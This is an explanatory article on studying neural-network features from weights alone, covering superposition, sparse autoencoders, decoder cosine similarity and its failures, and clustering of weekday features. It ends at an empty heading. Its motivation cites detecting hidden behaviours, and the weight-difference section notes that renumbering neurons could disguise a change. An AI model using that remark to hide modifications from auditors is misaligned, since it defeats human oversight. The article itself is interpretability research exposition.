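# Learning how a neural network's features are related from its weights alone

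## What does it mean to study features from the weights alone?

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with every input. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Most of its methods run the network on a large body of text and record the activations. Data-free analysis instead examines the stored weights without running any inputs through the network under study.

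The appeal of studying weights alone is clearest for behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that activation methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless somebody already knows which inputs to try. The weights, however, determine what the network will do on every input. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a language model that receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. It likens the task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. But a weight matrix, unlike a program, has no named variables, so a reader first needs to know what the variables are. They are usually taken to be features, which are directions in the network's internal state that represent a property of the input or a step of the computation.

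### Activations and the residual stream

The simplest part of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each entry of its input by the matching entry in a stored vector of weights, adds up the results to get the inner product, and passes that sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is many neurons side by side, and their weight vectors, stacked as rows, form the layer's weight matrix.

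Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit the view of this vector as a shared channel to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

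$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network of neurons, transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the stream, so a vector that layer 3 writes is still part of the sum when layer 10 reads it, unless a layer in between cancels it. Layer 10 reads the stream by taking inner products with the rows of its weight matrices. The inner product of a written vector with one of these rows therefore gives the strength of the direct connection between the two, and an analyst can compute it from the weights alone.

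Transformers do, however, apply an input-dependent scale factor to the stream before each block reads it, an operation called layer normalisation. The survey's simplified equations omit this step, on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb most of it and the remaining factor only reweights the contributions.

### Features, superposition and the Gram matrix

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction. When features with values $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are present, the activation vector is $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where each $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Some concepts seem to need a small subspace or a curve instead. Barez and colleagues also say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that changing it should change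 the network's behaviour to match. Checking the second condition requires running the network, so we can identify only candidate features from the weights alone.

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If only a few features are present at a time, a network can use this to store more features than it has dimensions and tolerate the small errors that result, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

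Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons that respond to several features do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Two features lie along perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't overlap because their directions are still perpendicular. Rotation doesn't change the inner product between the two directions, which is a good reason to work with inner products rather than neuron coordinates.

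The Gram matrix is the table of all these inner products. Take three features stored in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The inner product of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $-\tfrac12$, and that of $w_2$ and $w_3$ is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12$. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, the Gram matrix is

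$$G = W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ones on the diagonal are squared lengths, and the entries of $-\tfrac12$ are the overlaps. No three unit vectors in a plane have less total squared overlap. For $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $m$, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. Here that minimum is $\tfrac32$, which is exactly the sum of the six squares of $\tfrac14$.

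How the overlaps affect the network depends on which features occur together, and the Gram matrix doesn't record this. Suppose a later layer reads each feature by an inner product followed by a ReLU. If feature 1 is present alone with value $t$, the inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, the ReLU removes the negative ones, and the reading is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both present with value $t$, each reads as $t/2$. If all three are present with value $t$, their vectors cancel and the network's state is the same as for an empty input, so no method could recover the features from it.

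### Sparse autoencoders

The triangle's vectors came ready-made. In a trained language model the feature directions are unknown, and the most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. They run the model on a large corpus, collect the activation vectors $h$ at one place in it, and fit

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

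so as to make the average of $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$ small. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second charges for the total size of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry is one SAE feature, and it fires when it is above zero. Researchers usually hold the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at length one, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest entries.

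Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector. Most work identifies a feature with the decoder vector alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) identifies it with both vectors, because the encoder vector determines when the feature fires and the decoder vector is what the feature then adds to the reconstruction.

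The researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE, so that number is not a count of the model's own features. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million features in one dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were live.

### Recording firings or comparing vectors

With a dictionary in hand, there are two ways to ask whether features $i$ and $j$ belong together. An analyst can run the model on a corpus and count how often both fire on the same input, which is their co-activation. Two common features will often coincide by accident, so the count is more informative after division by the rate that chance would give:

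$$\frac{P(z_i > 0 \text{ and } z_j > 0)}{P(z_i > 0)\,P(z_j > 0)}.$$

Independent features score 1 on the measure that uses data. The data-free alternative is the cosine similarity of the two stored decoder vectors, which is their inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

These measures need not agree. Features that almost never occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Features that often occur together may end up perpendicular, so that each can be read without interference from the other, or partly aligned, so that each helps to reconstruct the other. According to Shi and colleagues, the outcome depends on the statistics of the features and on the training objective. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between incidental and structural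 sharing. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because hardly any text mentions both, whereas the days of the week might share them because their order matters to the model. An overlap of minus one half does not distinguish the two cases. To find duplicate features, Barez and colleagues suggest looking for high cosine similarity and treating co-activation as further evidence.

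Recording the texts on which a feature fires shows when it is active, but Liu and Deng object that this cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature switches on or off. The feature's stored vectors give more direct evidence of that change, since they can be multiplied with the matrices that read them. Liu and Deng still use real prompts to confirm their predictions, by switching features off and measuring the effect.

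### Two meanings of symmetry

Some comparisons between weights are meaningless, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's parameters that leave its function unchanged. One is renumbering the neurons in a layer, provided that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Another is multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, which works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

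Two neurons are enough to show the trouble. Both networks below take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

| | Network A: incoming | Network A: outgoing | Network B: incoming | Network B: outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | (10, 0) | 0.2 |

The incoming vectors of neuron 1 in A and neuron 1 in B are perpendicular, which wrongly suggests that the networks have nothing in common. The neuron that handles $x_1$ has two fifths of the total outgoing weight in A but one sixteenth in B. However, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives (2, 0) and (0, 3) in both networks, apart from their order. Attention has the same kind of freedom. It matches positions using a query matrix and a key matrix, and a matching change to the key matrix can undo an invertible change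 to the query matrix, so only their product has a fixed meaning.

This also affects the angles between features. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible matrix $M$ to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the input) and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. If $M$ doubles the horizontal coordinate of the triangle above, the cosine between $w_2$ and $w_3$ goes from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac17$, and the angle from 120 degrees to about 82, but the function is the same. The inner product of a written vector $w$ with a reading row $r$ does not change either, because $(rM^{-1})(Mw) = rw$. In a real transformer, layer normalisation depends on the length of the residual stream vector, which rules out most such stretching. That leaves mainly rotations, which preserve angles.

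Training can also favour some coordinates over others when the function the network computes does not require it. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that individual coordinates of the residual stream have some special meaning in practice, although in theory they have none. It tentatively attributes this to the way Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

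The features can have symmetries too. Three rotations and three reflections of the plane map the triangle onto itself. Rotating by 120 degrees, for example, takes $w_1$ to $w_2$, $w_2$ to $w_3$, and $w_3$ to $w_1$. The set of vectors these symmetries produce from $w_1$, called its orbit, is the whole triangle. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the idea with rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails as opposite ends of a third axis. A symmetry of this sort could reflect how the concepts are related, here that each hand sign beats one and loses to another. Parameter symmetries concern only how the network is written down. They can still obscure symmetries of the features, because renumbering the features shuffles the rows and columns of the Gram matrix and can hide a pattern in it. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use the frame operator, a matrix that does not depend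 on the numbering.

### How much data is in "data-free"?

Researchers use "data-free" and similar phrases for analyses that rest on quite different assumptions. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

**(a) The strictest degree uses only the model's own matrices.** Some directions still have names, because the embedding matrix, which translates tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which translates vectors back into token scores, each hold one vector per token. The analyst has to assume that these directions are useful for studying the rest of the network, and that the quantities compared stay the same under parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't affect what the network computes. *Weight Oracles* cites a 2020 result that statistics of the weights predict how well a network performs, without any inputs, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect.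 That is impressive, but the result predicts a single number for each network rather than a relation between two features, and the predictor had to learn from other networks whose performance had already been measured.

**(b) The decoder of an SAE.** Inspecting the decoder needs no data, but training the SAE did. Liu and Deng's method requires no activation data, yet it still depends on that earlier training whenever it starts from an SAE. This approach assumes that the decoder vectors match directions the model uses, and that the training corpus activated those directions. A concept that never came up in the corpus is unlikely to get a vector, which is a serious limit when the aim is to find behaviour on untested inputs. Good evaluation scores don't confirm these assumptions, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point came close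 to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

**(c) A weight difference.** The analyst subtracts a trusted model's weights from a suspect model's and studies the difference. This assumes that a trusted version exists and is clean, and that the suspect model was made by training it further, so that neuron 512 in one is still neuron 512 in the other. Networks A and B above compute the same function, yet their weights differ in every entry. Someone could therefore disguise a change by renumbering the neurons.

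**(d) Weights plus a few activation statistics.** Shi and colleagues describe a case where the two parts separate cleanly. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In a model whose MLPs give way to transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to an active feature $j$ in a later layer is

$$z_i \times \langle d_i, e_j\rangle,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. The second factor comes from weights alone. The first depends on the input, and an analyst can replace it with an average over a modest sample of text. That helps to set aside large connections that carry nothing in practice, among them interference weights, which exist only because features share dimensions. The formula holds attention patterns constant and is only as good as the transcoder's imitation of the MLP. The average, for its part,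 assumes that the sample resembles the inputs of concern. A feature that never fires in the sample gets an average of zero, and every connection leading out of it drops out of the account, however large the weight.

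## What does the angle between two decoder vectors tell us?

The angle between two decoder vectors, usually given as their cosine similarity, compares the directions in which two SAE features move the reconstruction when they fire. If the vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$ have length one and their cosine is $c$, then feature $i$ firing with strength $z$ moves the reconstruction by $zc$ along $d_j$ and by $z\sqrt{1-c^2}$ at right angles to it. Several of the studies below count a cosine of 0.7 or more as high, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This is far above the cosine between random vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, which is typically about 0.04 in absolute value.

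A high cosine therefore means that two features write in similar directions, and it is some evidence that they have similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that pairs of SAE features with higher decoder cosines tended to have more similar written descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.42). A high cosine does not show that the two features fire together or that one causes the other.

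### Writing alike without firing together

A small example in the plane shows why. Let the decoder vectors be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with cosine 0.8, and let every activation be $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$ with strengths that are never negative. Choose the encoder vectors $e_1 = (1, -\tfrac43)$ and $e_2 = (0, \tfrac53)$. Then

$$\langle e_1, d_1\rangle = \langle e_2, d_2\rangle = 1, \qquad \langle e_1, d_2\rangle = \langle e_2, d_1\rangle = 0,$$

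so the SAE recovers both strengths exactly. This works equally well if the features always occur together, never do, or occur independently, and the cosine is 0.8 in all three cases. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves the general result: decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when reconstruction is perfect.

The same work relates both measures to causal similarity, which is how similarly two features change the model's output across many inputs. If a fixed matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to a small change in the activation, causal similarity is the cosine of the angle between $Jd_i$ and $Jd_j$, multiplied by the co-activation (here weighted by firing strength and scaled between 0 and 1). Two features that never fire on the same input therefore score zero, no matter how closely their vectors align. $J$ can also change the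 angle between the vectors, because later layers may not use a direction the two features share.

The example also shows why encoder and decoder vectors differ. The cosine of $e_1$ with its own decoder vector $d_1$ is only 0.6, and the cosine between the two encoder vectors is $-0.8$. The encoder vector of feature 1 must detect feature 1 without picking up feature 2, so it tilts away from $d_2$. Under superposition, each feature overlaps with too many others for its encoder vector to exclude them all exactly, so the best encoder vector is a compromise. Zhang and Wang give another reason. Transformer activations cluster around a common mean direction, and a feature whose encoder vector pointed that way would fire on nearly every input. Training for sparsity therefore keeps encoder vectors almost perpendicular to that mean.

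The usual training objective allows two features to have nearly the same decoder vector but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder vectors and 0.21 between their encoder vectors. In the sample, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the model's activations at positions where neither feature was firing, both vectors usually raised the score of the same next token. Of all the pairs they counted as decoder-aligned, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions.

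### How splitting and absorption change the angles

SAE training can also produce angles that have little to do with how the underlying concepts are related. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting). Suppose each narrow vector is the broad direction plus its own perpendicular part, $a$ times as long, and that these parts are also perpendicular to each other. Any two of the narrow vectors then have cosine similarity $1/(1+a^2)$, which is 0.8 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.5 when $a$ is 1. The same concept can therefore appear as one vector or as several similar vectors, depending on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

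Absorption affects a general feature and a specific one that implies it, such as "begins with L" and "lion". Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the two, so that the word "lion" produces the activation $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector for "begins with L" | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Decoder vector for "lion" | $f_2$ | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ |
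| What fires on "lion" | both, at strength 1 | "lion" only, at strength 1.41 |
| Sparsity charge on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine of the two decoder vectors | 0 | 0.71 |

Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that for a family of SAEs running from no absorption to full absorption, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided that the specific feature ever occurs. In this example, absorption raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71 and stops the features from firing together, so an analyst who took the angle as a sign of co-activation would be wrong both with and without absorption.

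### Matching features across layers

All layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream, so one can also compare decoder vectors from SAEs at different depths. A close match between layers 14 and 15 suggests that the model carried the feature forward. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match that pairs every feature in layer $A$ with exactly one in layer $B$. In its simplest form, it picks the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

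$$\sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \big\rVert^2.$$

For vectors of length one, this is the same as maximising the total cosine. But activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and in the SAEs that SAE Match compares, each feature has a threshold that its input must exceed before it fires. SAE Match multiplies each feature's decoder vector by this threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's function unchanged but makes the comparison depend on scale as well as direction.

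On Google's Gemma 2, a language model judged whether written descriptions of the matched features meant the same thing, and found almost no agreement in the first layers and much more after the tenth. Features stayed recognisable for about five layers. Matching on decoder vectors alone worked about as well as using all the weights, but matching on encoder vectors alone worked poorly. Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the poor matches in early layers to neighbouring SAEs having very different numbers of active features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from the SAEs' developers that every SAE in this collection started from the same random seed, which probably made the features easier to match.

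The one-to-one rule is awkward when a feature splits or has no counterpart. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped it and simply took the nearest vector:

$$j = \arg\max_k\ \langle d_i^{(A)}, d_k^{(B)}\rangle.$$

One study took a feature in the residual stream after a layer and looked for its nearest match in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the MLP's output and the attention output. The cosines between the feature's decoder vector and those of its three matches suggest where the feature came from.

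| Best cosine in the earlier stream | Best cosine in the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | carried over unchanged |
| High | High | already present, then modified |
| Low | High | newly created in this layer |
| Low | Low | unexplained |

What counts as a high cosine varies by layer, so the labels involve some judgement. In one chain of particle-physics features, a layer-7 feature had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, and 0.30 with a dark-matter feature in the previous layer. Laptev and colleagues say the MLP modified an existing feature, but the label "newly created" would fit those cosines at least as well.

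Laptev and colleagues then ran Gemma 2 on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code to see whether the matched features were active on the same tokens. The cosines differed depending on which predecessors were active, which supports the method. However, the largest group of features had no active predecessor. They also subtracted predecessors from the model's activations to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest match worked more often than removing one picked at random from the five nearest. When a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them, and often it stayed on even then.

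### How many causal links does the cosine find?

Removing the nearest match can show that a link found by cosine is real, but not how many links cosine missed. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) first used activations to look for causal links, then checked how many of these a cosine threshold would have found.

They study triples of features, written $s + u \to t$. A state feature $s$ is active in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in the output of that layer's MLP, and a target feature $t$ in the stream afterwards. They ran Pythia-160M on 20 million tokens and recorded which features fired in layers 7 and 8. They kept triples that occurred often enough and in which $s$ and $u$ together predicted $t$ differently from what each predicted separately. This left 262,735 candidates.

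For the causal test, they found tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, subtracted only the contribution of $u$ from the MLP output, and recomputed $t$. The effect is

$$A = \frac{\text{mean of } t \text{ before removal} - \text{mean of } t \text{ after removal}}{\text{standard deviation of } t},$$

and they called it strong if it was at least 2 in either direction. They repeated the procedure on the larger Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there.

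| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

"Both cosines" means the cosine of $s$ with $t$ and the cosine of $u$ with $t$. In Pythia, flagging only the triples in which either cosine is at least 0.7 would therefore miss 88.0% of the strong effects. A high update–target cosine in Pythia has good precision but very poor recall. Of the 3,211 triples in which $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates, but those 2,254 triples are only 5.9% of the strong effects.

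The Gemma result is milder. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines would have included 68.2% of the strong effects, while the 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines would have included 13.8%. Droste and colleagues warn that testing only the top-ranked candidates makes it impossible to estimate recall for the full set. Even in Pythia, recall is measured only over candidates already selected using activations. The counts are also of triples, so a single link from $u$ to $t$ is counted once for each state feature that accompanies it.

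Droste and colleagues conclude that most strong transitions depend jointly on the state and update features. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it removes only $u$. In a smaller experiment they removed $s$ instead and measured $u$, and 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs showed a strong effect. That is good evidence that state features influence update features, at least among highly ranked pairs.

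There is a simpler reason for many of the misses. The target SAE reads the residual stream just after the MLP has added to it. Removing $u$ therefore changes the input to feature $t$ by exactly

$$-z_u\,\langle d_u, e_t\rangle,$$

where $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The decoder vector of $t$ does not appear. In the planar example above, an update along $d_2$ has cosine 0.8 with $d_1$ and no effect on feature 1. An update along $(0, -1)$ has cosine 0 with $d_1$ and raises the reading of feature 1 by $\tfrac43$ per unit. The poor recall is thus a finding about decoder cosines, and it leaves open how well the product of a decoder and an encoder vector, known as a virtual weight, would have done.

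### A well-placed decoder vector whose feature never fires

The gap between the two vectors also matters when researchers use cosine similarity to check whether an SAE has found a known concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that represented 22 of 32 synthetic features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations, found the decoder vector nearest to each true feature, then presented that feature alone to see whether the matching SAE feature fired.

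In a poor SAE, which allowed 13 features to be active at once, the match never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's abstract says these 17 matches had passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but its text identifies only one above that threshold, at 0.92. In a rerun, 18 features passed the threshold, and 3 of their matches never fired. A good SAE, limited to 4 active features, recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matches never fired despite having cosines above 0.999.

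These failures looked like near-perfect matches because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common when checking recovery. The toy network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one decoder vector for each pair. Its ReLU lets that SAE feature fire for one member of the pair but not the other. In the rerun, this explains every match that never fired, in both SAEs. Anyone who kept the sign would have seen a cosine near $-1$ and rejected the match. The match at 0.92 in the first run is more troubling, because other SAE features apparently kept filling the limited number of active places.

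Evidence from language models is limited. Bal tried 83 concepts on GPT-2 small with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, but one of the seven matches never fired. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) had a better result with SAEs for a Llama model. It selected 2,872 features whose decoder vectors lay close to the embedding of a particular token, and every one fired on that token at least once in 4,096 text sequences. That is a weak test, but removing the feature also lowered the token's score in 88.3% of cases. Decoder vectors seem to be a fair guide to when a feature fires when the feature stands for a single token, which is probably the easiest case.

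### Would another training run give the same angles?

The angle between two decoder vectors is of little use if it depends on the random seed used to train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations, in the same order, from different seeds. They paired the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise. Agreement between seeds was better for SAEs with the older ReLU design than for those that keep only the $k$ largest entries.

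The feature directions an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same definition of a shared feature to SAEs for Gemma 2, comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design, the shared fraction was 2.2% after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 50 million, so an SAE can reconstruct well before its feature directions have settled.

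In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that the angles within a single dictionary help predict which features recur across seeds. For each feature in an SAE on Pythia-70M, they averaged the cosines with its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features, those with a high average, were more reproducible than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this crowding score ranks the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency.

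A crowded feature might have a close match in another SAE only because many vectors are nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Stable features and their matches in another SAE fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03. So a close match across seeds is usually the same feature, even though close neighbours within a dictionary usually fire on different tokens.

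These studies test whether single vectors recur, which is weaker than showing that the angles between them recur. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows each vector to turn by up to 46 degrees, so the angle between two "shared" features could in principle change by as much as 91 degrees. In Lim and colleagues' main experiment, the average best match between seeds had a cosine of 0.79, or about 38 degrees. An analyst relying on a particular angle should therefore check it in several independently trained dictionaries.

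Groups of decoder vectors may be more dependable than single pairs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that do not recur individually across training seeds tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Training with a different seed seems to divide the same subspace into different directions. The unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so the angles that fail to recur often belong to features that matter less.

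## Can clustering decoder vectors find families such as the days of the week?

Some features belong to a family whose members have a definite arrangement, and the days of the week are the standard example. If the members of a family have similar decoder vectors, an analyst can find the family by clustering the whole dictionary, without knowing in advance what to look for. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In both models, one cluster held the days of the week, in order around a circle. They found the cluster from the decoder vectors alone but needed data to see the circle.

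### From cosines to a circle

In its simplest form, the method has five steps:

| Step | Uses data? |
|---|---|
| 1. Link every pair of decoder vectors and label each link with their cosine | No |
| 2. Cut the links whose cosine is below a threshold | No |
| 3. Treat each set of vectors that links still join, directly or through other vectors, as a cluster | No |
| 4. Run text through the model and reconstruct each activation from one cluster's features alone | Yes |
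| 5. Project these reconstructions onto a plane and look for a circle | Yes |

Engels and colleagues clustered the Mistral SAE's 65,536 features by linking each decoder vector to its two nearest neighbours and removing links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features. They inspected about 2,000 of them by hand and found the days and the months, but no other clear case. For GPT-2's roughly 25,000 features they used spectral clustering, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The number of groups has to be chosen in advance, and they chose 1,000. They inspected about half of these and found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century.

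They chose the plane in step 5 using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions. The first mostly tracked how strongly the features fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues also devised a test that does not rely on a person recognising a circle. They count a family as reducible if some rotation splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like dog breeds with a separate direction each. Their scores measure how far a cluster is from either case. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so a person inspecting the highest-scoring clusters first would have reached all three early. It is unclear whether the other high-scoring clusters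 are families that nobody recognised or false alarms.

The weekday plane also affects the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and moved its layer-8 activations within the plane to the position of a different day. On average, the score of the original answer fell 2.01 below that of the answer for the new day. A plane fitted directly to activations did slightly better, at 2.58. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, only the one from clustering still worked. GPT-2 has the weekday circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so a circle in the dictionary doesn't guarantee that the model can do arithmetic with it.

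### Which thresholds keep the week together?

Suppose that an SAE has one decoder vector per day and that the seven vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring days are then $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart. Real weekday vectors probably also share a component that stands for "weekday" in general. If that component is perpendicular to the circle and $a$ times as long as its radius, two days separated by an angle $\theta$ have cosine

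$$\frac{\cos\theta + a^2}{1 + a^2}.$$

| Days apart | No shared component | Shared component of equal length ($a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

Without the shared component, any threshold below 0.62 keeps the family together. Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, but links through Tuesday and Wednesday still join them. Above 0.62, all seven links disappear and each vector is left on its own. The shared component raises that limit to 0.81. The threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues chose keeps the family together in both cases, but a threshold of 0.7 does so only with the shared component.

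Real spacing is uneven, so a high threshold may cut some links in the ring. Cutting one link leaves the seven days connected in a chain, but cutting two splits them into separate clusters. A low threshold can merge unrelated groups, because a single vector close to both a weekday and something unrelated is enough to join them. When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold for Mistral, low values put everything in one cluster and high values isolated every feature, but they could identify the weekdays across a fairly wide range in between. They could check this because they already knew which cluster they wanted. An analyst searching for an unknown family has no known cluster to check against, and the right threshold for one family may break up another.

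Finding a cluster doesn't show that its members form a circle either. Seven vectors that each combine the shared component with a perpendicular direction of their own would have a cosine of 0.5 for every pair, and would also form one cluster. With exactly one vector per day, the full table of cosines would distinguish this arrangement from a circle. But an SAE may have several vectors for Sunday and none for Tuesday, so the shape of the reconstructed activations is a safer guide.

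### Should a circle produce a cluster at all?

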